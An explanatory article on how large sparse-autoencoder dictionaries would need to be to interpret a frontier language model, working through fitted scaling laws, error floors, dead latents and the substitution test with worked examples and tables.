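# How large a sparse dictionary would a frontier model need? Estimates from scaling laws, their cost, and what follows for interpretability

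## Sparse dictionaries and the claim that they must grow to billions of latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can recognise. Each part corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's activations, and the directions an SAE learns make up its dictionary. Early dictionaries for language models held thousands of directions. In 2024 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI described dictionaries of up to 34 million and 16 million directions, respectively. They judged both incomplete, and OpenAI suggested that a full dictionary might need billions or trillions. Any estimate at that scale extrapolates from curves fitted to much smaller dictionaries.

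### Why single neurons are hard to read

A transformer, the standard design for language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of d numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The values in this list at a given layer are the token's activation vector. The layers also contain neurons, each of which outputs a single number. An obvious way to find out what a model represents is to see which inputs make each neuron fire.

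This works badly because most neurons fire for several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more properties of its input than it has neurons and gives each property its own combination of neurons. At most d directions can be exactly perpendicular in a d-dimensional space, but far more can be nearly perpendicular when d is large. If only a few properties are present at once, the overlap between their directions causes little interference.

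Superposition may not be the only cause of mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, including models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, and the neurons still came out mixed. In their explanation, a single neuron is either on or off, and the input is one of four equally likely kinds, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for one kind only, the model predicts that kind correctly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. The team concluded that it was better to leave the model as it was and look for the directions afterwards.

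### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one score for each of n latents, the SAE's own units, where n is usually much larger than d. A sparsity rule pushes nearly all of these scores to zero. The decoder stores one direction per latent and rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are still on:

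x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here b is a fixed offset, zᵢ is the activation of latent i, and dᵢ is its direction. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, on millions or billions of activation vectors, to bring x̂ close to x.

The two companies used different sparsity rules. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) penalizes latent activity. Its loss is the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a constant times the sum of the latent activations, each multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. Without that multiplication, the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions. This kind of penalty, known as an L1 penalty, also shrinks activations that ought to be large. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with a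 rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes only the squared distance. The researcher chooses k, the number of active latents per token, in advance.

A toy case with d = 4, eight latents, k = 3 and no offset shows the arithmetic. Let the activation vector be x = (5, 4, 3, 2), and let the encoder's three largest scores be 5, 5 and 2. TopK discards the other five scores. If the three surviving latents have the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), the decoder computes

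5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) + 5 × (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) = (4, 5, 2, 3).

Each of the four numbers is off by 1, so the squared error is 4. Researchers usually divide this by the error from always guessing the average activation vector. If that average is zero here, the baseline is 5² + 4² + 3² + 2² = 54, and the normalized error is 4/54, or about 0.07, which means the three latents explain about 93% of the variance. For a real SAE, researchers compute both errors over a large sample of tokens.

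A latent is an artefact of this training, which gives it a direction that helps lower the SAE's loss. That direction may or may not match anything the language model uses. From here on, a feature is a property that the language model represents, and a concept is something a person can name and look for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic and OpenAI both call their latents "features", which makes their claims easy to misread as counts of what the model contains.

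The number of latents in a dictionary is only loosely tied to the number of features in the model. When Templeton and colleagues looked at the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active latent was one for that bridge. The next four were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by spreading latents densely over the whole space, but it would reveal no structure. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the team behind Gemma Scope, a suite of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, noted that many of its latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

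### Power laws with a floor

As a dictionary grows, its error tends to fall along a curve of the form

y = a·x^(−b) + e

where y is the error, x is the number of latents (or the amount of compute), and a, b and e are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. The first term is a power law: each tenfold increase in x shrinks it by the same proportion. The constant e is the error floor, which growth along that curve never removes. What lies above the floor is the reducible error.

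For an invented curve with a = 1, b = 0.1 and e = 0.1, a million latents give an error of 0.35 and a billion give 0.23. Making the dictionary a thousand times larger about halves the reducible part of the error, from 0.25 to 0.13. In general, halving the reducible error requires 2^(1/b) times as many latents, so small exponents lead to enormous dictionaries, and small mistakes in the exponent greatly change the size required. With b = 0.08 instead of 0.1, the factor would be about 5,800 rather than 1,000.

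Extrapolation assumes that the fitted constants still hold at sizes nobody has trained, and the data are often insufficient to determine those constants. Between 100,000 and 10 million latents, the invented curve above stays within about 0.002 of a second curve with no floor, y = 0.947·x^(−0.0714). That difference is smaller than the noise in many experiments. Yet the error on the second curve reaches 0.1 at roughly 47 trillion latents, while on the first it never falls that low.

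Real fits have the same weakness. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,000 to 128,000 latents on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with an average of 32 active latents per token. They fitted 96 runs with a law that has one term for dictionary size, one for the amount of training data, and a constant. The constant sets a ceiling of 0.760 on explained variance, and the best observed value was 0.7197. Taken literally, the fit implies that unlimited latents and data would still leave 24% of the variance unexplained. But in the same study, a dictionary of only 32,000 latents reached 0.763 on the same layer, with a different sparsity rule and about 100 active latents per token. The ceiling is therefore specific to one training setup, and Koriagin and colleagues note that it depends on the layer, the objective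 and the sparsity as well as the model.

Gao and colleagues found that a floor substantially improved their fits too, although they were at first unsure that there should be one. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, that a sparse dictionary can hardly compress. Leaving out noise may do little harm, but a larger dictionary of the same design is the wrong way to capture another kind of structure.

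### The large training runs

Anthropic first used scaling laws to tune its methods on cheap runs before launching expensive ones. Templeton and colleagues then trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized production model. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, fewer than one latent in 100,000 was therefore active on an average token.

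Many of the rest were dead, meaning that they did not fire once over a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead latents rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 35% in the one with 4 million latents and 65% in the one with 34 million. Going from 4 million latents to 34 million therefore made the dictionary eight times larger but increased the number of live latents only about fourfold.

OpenAI's largest SAE had 16 million latents. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's residual stream, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, and split the work 512 ways across processors. They kept the share of dead latents down to 7% by initializing each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and adding a second loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. In smaller tests without such measures, up to 90%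 of latents died.

| Subject model | Latents | Dead | Live latents | A billion is larger than the live part by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.05 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | 970 times |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 370 times |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | 85 times |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million | 67 times |

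OpenAI's dictionary therefore had more live latents than the other, although it was half the nominal size. Limited compute kept the team from training it until the error stopped falling, so the curve for fully trained dictionaries excludes it and is based on smaller runs.

Later work does not seem to have focused on making individual dictionaries larger. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026) still uses the 2024 runs, with 16 million and 34 million latents, as its examples of scale. Recent open dictionaries are far smaller. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for seven Qwen language models, has between 32,000 and 128,000 latents per layer, and the experiments in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) go up to 524,000 on a 2-billion-parameter model. A billion latents would be nearly 2,000 times the largest of these. Unlike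 the 2024 runs, *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of its models, and for a model with 48 layers its widest dictionaries add up to about six million latents. Companies may have trained larger dictionaries without publishing them.

### The claims

The figure of billions or trillions comes from OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the web post that accompanied the paper by Gao and colleagues. The team wrote that to map the concepts in frontier models fully, "we may need to scale to billions or trillions of features". That range covers at least three orders of magnitude. A dictionary with one billion latents would be about 60 times larger than one with 16 million, and a dictionary with one trillion would be about 60,000 times larger.

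Templeton and colleagues did not estimate how many latents a complete dictionary would need. They thought it "quite likely" that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, even in the one layer they studied. They expected that finding all the features in every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They called this untenable and concluded that the field had to find much more efficient algorithms.

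Neither company published a derivation. OpenAI's post has no calculation that leads from 16 million to a billion, and Gao and colleagues, introducing their scaling experiments, hypothesize only that a faithful representation of GPT-4's state will take "large numbers of sparse features". Templeton and colleagues wrote that they "don't have an estimate of how many features there are". They also did not know how they would tell if they had found them all, and doubted whether that was the right way to frame the problem.

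They did publish a reason to take the compute claim seriously. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the product of the number of latents and training steps, and in their experiments the best use of additional compute was to increase both. If the two had to grow at the same rate, a dictionary a hundred times larger would take ten thousand times as much compute to train. This makes the direction of the claim plausible but does not establish how many latents are enough.

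The size a dictionary needs depends on what it has to capture. One criterion is how accurately it reconstructs the activations, measured by normalized error, which is what the scaling laws describe most directly. Another is how well it preserves the model's predictions. Researchers test this by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. By that test, OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents left GPT-4 about as good as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. A third criterion is how many concepts on some list have a latent of their own. OpenAI's statement about billions or trillions is about concepts, but its researchers fitted their curves to the error in reconstructing activations. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. A concept that appears once in a billion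 tokens adds almost nothing to the average error, whether or not the dictionary has a latent for it.

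## Capturing most of the activations: what the fitted error curves predict

Reconstruction accuracy is the easiest of the three criteria to use in calculations. Gao and colleagues published two fitted laws for GPT-4, one relating error to SAE training compute and the other to the number of latents. Solving either law for a target, such as 90% of the variance explained, gives an estimate of the compute or number of latents needed to reach it. Each law includes an error floor, and for ambitious targets the estimate depends almost entirely on the value of the floor.

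### Error and compute

For the compute law, Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes and recorded the lowest error they could reach with each amount of compute, even where longer training would have lowered the error further. They fitted

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

where L is the normalized error and C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of the compute that went into GPT-4's pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. An SAE that took as much compute as GPT-4's own pretraining would have C = 1 and an error of 0.146, so it would explain about 85% of the variance.

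Solving for C gives

C = (0.056 / (L − 0.09))^(1/0.084)

Explaining 80% of the variance requires an L of 0.20, which gives a C of about 0.0003, or 0.03% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Explaining 85% would take 44% of that compute, and explaining 90% would take about 800 million times GPT-4's entire pretraining compute.

These numbers climb so fast because the exponent is small. Each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 18% of the reducible error (the part above the floor), and halving it takes 2^(1/0.084), or about 3,800, times as much compute. The reducible error is 0.11 at 80% of variance explained and 0.01 at 90%. Going from 80% to 90% therefore takes about three and a half halvings, which multiply the compute by 2.5 trillion.

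The runs behind the law used roughly a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, with dictionaries of about 10,000 to 10 million latents, and the smallest did not fit the trend well. Over that range the fitted error falls from 0.41 to 0.24. Reaching the 80% target would take about 30 times the compute of the largest run, which is a modest extrapolation by the standards of scaling laws. The other targets lie far outside the data. The 85% target would take about 44,000 times the largest run's compute, and the 90% target about 80 trillion times.

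### How much depends on the floor

With the other constants fixed, lowering the floor from 0.09 to 0.08 doubles the reducible error allowed at 90%, from 0.01 to 0.02. The compute required falls by a factor of 3,800, from 800 million times GPT-4's pretraining compute to about 210,000 times. Rounding alone has a similar effect, because Gao and colleagues give the floor to two decimal places and the fitted value could be anything from 0.085 to 0.095. Again with the other constants fixed, reaching 90% would take about 6 million times GPT-4's pretraining compute if the floor were 0.085 and about 3 trillion times if it were 0.095. If the floor were 0.10 or higher, no amount of compute would be enough to reach 90%.

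If the floor is lowered while the other constants are held fixed, the curve would no longer fit the same runs, so a fairer comparison lets the other constants adjust. The curve 0.08 + 0.0625 · C^(−0.0802) stays within 0.001 of the published one throughout the range of the data, so the two would be hard to distinguish in experiments with ordinary noise. The table shows the compute each version requires, as a share or multiple of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

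| Variance explained | Published law, floor 0.09 | Floor 0.08, other constants unchanged | Floor 0.08, other constants adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 85% | 44% | 7% | 24% |
| 90% | 800 million times | 210,000 times | 1.5 million times |

The 80% estimate is nearly the same under the two curves that fit the data, while the 85% estimate differs by a factor of about two and the 90% estimate by a factor of more than 500. All versions put 90% out of reach for an SAE of this design, but the exact multiple means very little.

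### Error and the number of latents

The compute law does not give a dictionary size directly. For that, Gao and colleagues fitted a joint law to dictionaries that they had trained to convergence, meaning until the error had almost stopped falling. It has the form

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

where n is the number of latents, k is the number active on each token, and the logarithms are natural. The six constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085.

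The formula is simpler than it looks. For any fixed k, the first term is a power law in n with the exponent −(0.017 + 0.042 ln k), so extra latents help more when more of them can be active at once. The second term is the floor, which equals about 0.267 · k^(−0.085) and falls slowly as k rises. With 128 active latents per token, the law reduces to

L(n, 128) = 2.14 · n^(−0.221) + 0.177

At 16 million latents, the size of OpenAI's largest dictionary, the fitted curve gives an error of about 0.23. The error falls to 0.20 at a billion latents and 0.18 at a trillion, which is almost exactly the floor. These values assume training to convergence, which OpenAI's dictionary did not reach.

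| Active latents per token | Error at 16 million latents | At 1 billion | At 1 trillion | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Making the dictionary 60 times larger therefore raises explained variance by about three percentage points at k = 128. Solving for n at the same k shows that explaining 80% of the variance would take about 800 million latents, 81% about 10 billion, and 82% about 7 trillion. No dictionary would be large enough to explain 83%. OpenAI's "billions or trillions" covers a range of about two percentage points here. If "most of the activations" meant 75%, about 4 million latents would be enough.

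This extrapolation is also long. Gao and colleagues plot the joint law for about 10,000 to 100,000 latents and for k from 32 to 512. Sixteen million latents is 160 times the upper end of that range, and a billion is 10,000 times.

The two laws also disagree. The compute law has a floor of 0.09, while the joint law's floor is at least 0.16 for every k in its range. The joint law describes dictionaries trained to convergence, whose error should be no higher than that of dictionaries of the same size and sparsity that stopped training early. At about 12% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, the compute law predicts a lower error than the joint law does for an unlimited dictionary with 512 active latents. Either at least one of the laws fails before that point, or the compute-optimal runs used many more active latents. Each law's floor is an estimate extrapolated from its own set of runs, not a measured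 property of GPT-4.

Raising k can lower the error floor only to a limited extent. Under the joint law, a floor of 0.10 would take roughly 100,000 active latents per token, far too many for the law to apply. As k approaches d, the number of dimensions in the activation vector, reconstruction becomes trivial because d directions are enough to rebuild any vector. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this change in GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller OpenAI model with d = 768. From about k = 256, and clearly at k = 512, the SAEs began to learn many latents that were active much of the time and resembled the few directions that account for most of the variance. Error then depended much less on the number of latents, and the densely active latents were noticeably harder to interpret.

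Gao and colleagues also trained on passages of only 64 tokens, and found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct. They suggest that the residual stream carries more features at later positions, and they acknowledge that 64 tokens may be too few to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. A dictionary meant to work on long documents might therefore have a higher error than these laws predict at the same size and sparsity.

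### Smaller and larger subject models

Gao and colleagues took the idea of a compute-optimal curve from a study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, published in *Circuits Updates* (2024). Lindsey's team trained SAEs on the residual stream after the third layer of a small, four-layer transformer. They varied the number of latents and training steps while keeping the learning rate, batch size and other settings fixed. For each amount of compute, they looked for the combination with the lowest loss.

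Their loss was the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty on latent activity, so it measured both reconstruction and sparsity. They found it a useful guide to a dictionary's quality, although they had no gold standard to check it against. Losses calculated with different penalty weights cannot be compared, and the team chose the weight by looking at which latents were most useful for later analysis. They expected the details to vary with the model and the layer, and they warned that the relationship between loss and usefulness "is imperfect and may break down at sufficient scale".

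Another note in the same collection, on SAE training methods, reports that in some cases training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but reduced the number of active latents by 30%. Two dictionaries with almost the same loss can therefore describe each token quite differently.

The note also includes an SAE with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of a four-layer model, which reached a normalized error of about 0.10 with 82 active latents per token. For a dictionary of the same size and sparsity on GPT-4, the joint law gives 0.36. The size of this gap is uncertain because the two teams used different sparsity rules, layers and data. Gao and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in a more careful experiment, in which they trained SAEs on a family of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup.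 The smallest had used about a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. With 32 active latents per token, the larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

The slower fall matters more than the higher starting point because its effect compounds. At k = 32, the joint law for GPT-4 has an exponent of 0.163, so halving the reducible error takes about 70 times as many latents. If a later, larger model had an exponent of 0.13 (an invented value), it would take about 200 times as many. The published laws are for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and a newer frontier model may well need a larger dictionary for the same accuracy. However, the experiment held k fixed. A larger model might represent more features at once, and 32 active latents would then miss more of its activity, however large the dictionary. Allowing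 more active latents could reduce some of that error.

### What the floor might be

A language model's scaling law has a floor because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. That uncertainty can't explain a floor in an SAE's error, because the SAE receives the activation vector as its input and only has to reproduce it.

Gao and colleagues, who suspected that the activations contain noise or other kinds of structure, expect an SAE to learn the less structured parts more slowly. As an extreme case, they trained SAEs with 32 active latents on random Gaussian vectors of 768 numbers, which have no structure. As the number of latents grew, the error fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations of GPT-2 small, which are also 768 numbers long. Halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents at an exponent of 0.26 and about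 34 million times as many at 0.04.

On this account, the apparent floor is a component of the error that falls too slowly for the experiments to show. Between 10,000 and 100,000 latents, an error with an exponent of 0.04 would shrink by only 9%, so a fit over that range could easily represent it as a constant. Between 100,000 and a billion latents, it would shrink by 31%. The joint law would then overestimate the error of very large dictionaries, although the extra latents would mostly memorise noise.

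Noise is only one possible explanation for the remaining error. The model may also represent things in ways that a sparse sum of fixed directions cannot express efficiently, or the encoder may choose the wrong latents from a dictionary that already contains the right ones. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to separate these possibilities by studying the error vector, which is the difference between an activation vector and its reconstruction. They used existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activation vectors from ordinary text.

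They fitted a linear map that predicts the SAE's error from the activation vector. They called the part of the error that the map could predict linear error and the rest nonlinear error. A dictionary may lack a latent for some feature. If that feature adds a fixed direction to the activation vector, in an amount that a weighted sum of the vector's numbers can recover, then its missing contribution is a linear function of the activation, so a linear map can predict it. Error that no linear map can predict is therefore less likely to consist of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would pick up.

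The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. Wider dictionaries had less linear error, as expected if they were learning features that narrower ones had missed. But in the middle layers of both Gemma models, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, when the number of active latents was held fixed. Larger and smaller dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated the two trends, total error levelled off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain even in an extremely wide dictionary.

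In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionary size grew, although few SAEs were available for those layers and the trend is uncertain. They also acknowledge that it is a hypothesis that the error, where it is constant across existing dictionaries, would stay constant in much larger ones.

They also tested whether the two kinds of error differ. They took one Gemma SAE with 16,000 latents, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each error for about 100 million tokens. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, and the one trained on linear error left 54%. Latents from the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. The new SAE still explained about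 two fifths of the nonlinear error, so that error has considerable structure.

Two further results suggest that the nonlinear error is not just noise. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model, its predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. If the nonlinear error were noise with no effect on the model's output, restoring it should have made little difference. They could also predict between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error from the SAE reconstructions of earlier components of the model, which is a small share but more than the zero expected from pure noise.

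To test the encoder, they kept the directions that an SAE had learned and replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches step by step for a good combination of latents for each activation vector. The search used the same number of active latents as the original encoder. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so poor selection of latents seems to account for little of the floor. The test doesn't show whether a better encoder during training would have led to a better dictionary, because the search could use only directions learned with the original encoder.

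Some of the nonlinear error could come from ordinary features that are too rare for any existing dictionary to have learned. A linear map can recover missing features cleanly only when they do not overlap much. If the dictionary lacks far more features than the activation vector has dimensions, their contributions overlap, and a linear map can predict only part of the sum. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) suggests two possible causes of this error, an extraordinary number of rare features and mistaken assumptions in the design of SAEs, and examines what happens when single features vary along several dimensions. More latents would help if rare features were the main cause, although it might take a great many of them.

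### Other fits and other layers

Fits to other dictionaries give quite different constants. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the joint law to cases where only some of a dictionary's latents are used, and fits it to TopK SAEs with 16,000 to 65,000 latents. The fitted floor has the same form as the one for GPT-4, with ζ = −2.13 and η = −0.13. For 128 active latents, these constants imply a floor of about 0.06, roughly a third of the value for GPT-4. The fit accounts for 97.8% of the variation in the data, but the largest dictionary is only four times the size of the smallest. A good overall fit across such a narrow range is weak evidence for the value of the floor.

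Some researchers have fitted error curves without a floor. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this for SAEs applied to text embeddings of astronomy and computer science abstracts. These embeddings are vectors that summarise whole documents, rather than activations from a language model's internal layers. The fitted power laws in compute have an exponent of 0.11 with 16 active latents and 0.16 with 64, so halving the error takes about 550 times as much compute with 16 latents and 76 times as much with 64. As in the law for GPT-4, allowing more active latents makes the curve steeper.

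The fitted law also depends on the layer. The laws for GPT-4 come from a single layer. To test whether one set of constants could describe a whole model, *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted the joint law separately to each of the 68 layers in the two smaller Gemma 2 models, using 844 SAEs in all. The exponent for dictionary size varied from layer to layer, and the shape of the activations predicted it better than layer depth alone.

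In their explanation, a layer's activation vectors lie on a curved surface within the larger space. The surface has an intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways a point can move along it, and a curvature, how quickly it bends away from a flat plane. An SAE combines a few straight directions at a time, so it must approximate the curved surface with flat pieces. To vary the two properties separately, Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. Intrinsic dimension controlled how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature controlled how much error remained at the largest size they trained.

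This makes curvature a plausible source of at least part of the floor, and it would explain why noise-like error can still affect the model. The evidence from real models is weaker than the evidence from artificial surfaces. Only two dictionary sizes were available at every layer of a given model, which is too few to estimate a floor, so most of the fits omit it. Zaher and colleagues note that omitting the floor makes the exponent look smaller. At the six layers where more sizes were available, the estimated floors were higher for surfaces with greater dimension and curvature, as their account predicts. A dictionary with enough latents can also cover a curved surface with ever smaller flat pieces, so curvature does not impose an absolute limit.

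The scaling laws for GPT-4 do not give a single dictionary size for a whole frontier model, because a size that explains 80% of the variance at one layer may explain more or less at another. The required size also depends on the design of the SAE. Gao and colleagues found that, with 128 active latents, error fell faster as the dictionary grew under TopK than under the older design with an L1 penalty.

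### Whether errors at different sizes are comparable

Using error to choose a dictionary size would be a problem even if the fitted curve were perfectly reliable. Gao and colleagues argue that comparing errors between dictionaries of different widths is unfair, because a wider dictionary has a looser information bottleneck. The SAE describes each activation vector by which latents are active and how strongly. With more latents to choose from, that description can carry more information, so a lower error is easier to achieve.

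Specifying which 128 latents are active takes about 2,350 bits if the dictionary has 16 million latents and about 3,110 bits if it has a billion. The description is about a third longer for the larger dictionary, even though the number of active latents is the same. Some of the predicted fall in error from 0.23 to 0.20 would come from this extra information, whether or not the additional latents matched anything that GPT-4 represents.

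Language model developers want low prediction error, so it makes sense for them to use compute wherever it reduces that error most. With an SAE, however, reconstruction is a means of obtaining the latents, so Gao and colleagues call training for the lowest error at a given compute budget "arguably unprincipled". Training every dictionary to convergence, as they did for the joint law, removes the effect of stopping early, but comparisons between dictionaries of different widths remain uneven.

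## Capturing most of the model's predictions

Reconstruction error weights errors in all directions of the activation vector equally, but the model's later layers depend on some directions far more than others. An SAE could reproduce 95% of the variance and still lose the small component that determines the next word. Measuring how much worse the model's predictions become using the reconstruction can reveal such a loss.

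### The substitution test

In the substitution test, the model runs as usual except that the SAE's reconstructions replace the activation vectors at one layer. The loss on each token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. The added loss is the average increase that the substitution causes. An added loss of 0.1 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 10% less probability than before.

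Many researchers also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole probability distribution before and after the substitution. If the substitution helps on some tokens and hurts on others, the two effects cancel in the added loss, but both increase the KL divergence.

Neuronpedia's online catalogue entry *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives results for one small dictionary, with 16,384 latents, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The model's loss is 2.94 nats normally and 3.05 when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the layer's output, an increase of 0.11 nats. Removing the layer's output altogether raises the loss to 12.44 nats, almost exactly what a model would get by guessing uniformly among Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 possible tokens (ln 256,000 is about 12.45).

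### Why one dictionary scores both 98.2% and 10%

A common score, loss recovered, places the SAE on a scale between these two extremes:

loss recovered = (loss with the layer zeroed − loss with the SAE) / (loss with the layer zeroed − normal loss)

For the Gemma dictionary, this is (12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94), or about 99%. The score is high partly because the baseline is poor. Zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the model has computed up to that point, including the identity of the current token. A reconstruction that raised the loss to 4 nats would still score 89%, even though the correct token would typically receive only about a third of its normal probability.

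Gao and colleagues make this objection too, and they give the score for their largest GPT-4 dictionary, 98.2%, only in a footnote. They prefer the compute-equivalent, which is the pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as GPT-4 running on the dictionary's reconstructions. For this dictionary, it is 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

An example shows how both numbers can be right. Suppose that zeroing the layer raises GPT-4's loss by 9 nats, slightly less than the 9.5 for Gemma. The missing 1.8% is then an added loss of 0.16 nats. Suppose also that GPT-4's own loss is 0.4 nats above its floor, and that this reducible part shrinks with an exponent of 0.15 as pretraining compute grows. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a reducible loss of 0.4 × 10^0.15, or about 0.56 nats, which is 0.16 more than GPT-4's. The 9 nats, the 0.4 nats and the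 exponent are invented, but they show how a gap that looks negligible beside the effect of zeroing a layer can correspond to a tenfold difference in compute. The same inputs give the following conversions.

| Added loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Compute-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 95.6% | 1% |
| 0.16 | 98.2% | 10% |
| 0.044 | 99.5% | 50% |
| 0.006 | 99.93% | 90% |

Nearly all the differences that matter for a frontier model fall within the last few percentage points of loss recovered. The compute-equivalent spreads these differences over a wider range. A score of 10% means that GPT-4 running on the dictionary's reconstructions has the same average loss as a language model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, not that the dictionary contains a tenth of what GPT-4 knows. A model trained with that much compute would still be capable, and its strengths and weaknesses could differ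 from those of GPT-4 running on reconstructions.

### From 16 million latents to a billion

Extending the 10% result to a larger dictionary requires three conversions: from the number of latents to reconstruction error, from reconstruction error to added loss, and from added loss to compute. The joint scaling law covers the first conversion. For the second, Gao and colleagues found that added loss and KL divergence follow a clean power law in reconstruction error when k stays fixed and only dictionary size changes. They show this for GPT-2 small and GPT-4, though with less confidence in the GPT-4 runs.

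They plot the relationship but do not give its coefficients, GPT-4's loss in nats, the increase in loss from zeroing the layer, or the curve they used to convert loss into compute. They report the compute-equivalent for only one dictionary, so there is no series of values to extrapolate from.

The table below replaces the missing numbers with assumptions to show what kind of answer would result. It keeps the invented inputs from the illustration, sets k at 128, and assumes that the 16-million-latent dictionary reached the error that the joint law predicts. It gives results for two exponents for the second conversion.

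| Latents | Reconstruction error | Compute-equivalent if added loss is proportional to error | Compute-equivalent if it is proportional to error squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.23 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 0.20 | 14% | 18% |
| 1 trillion | 0.18 | 16% | 23% |
| Unlimited | 0.18 | 17% | 24% |

If added loss is a power law in reconstruction error, it can't reach zero while the reconstruction error has a floor. The floor in the joint law therefore limits the compute-equivalent that a dictionary of any size can reach. With these inputs, an unlimited dictionary could reach 50% only if added loss rose with roughly the fifth power of the error. The 16-million-latent dictionary stopped short of convergence, so its actual error was probably higher than 0.23, and a fully trained successor would gain somewhat more than the table shows. The result also depends on whether the floor is real,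 which is uncertain.

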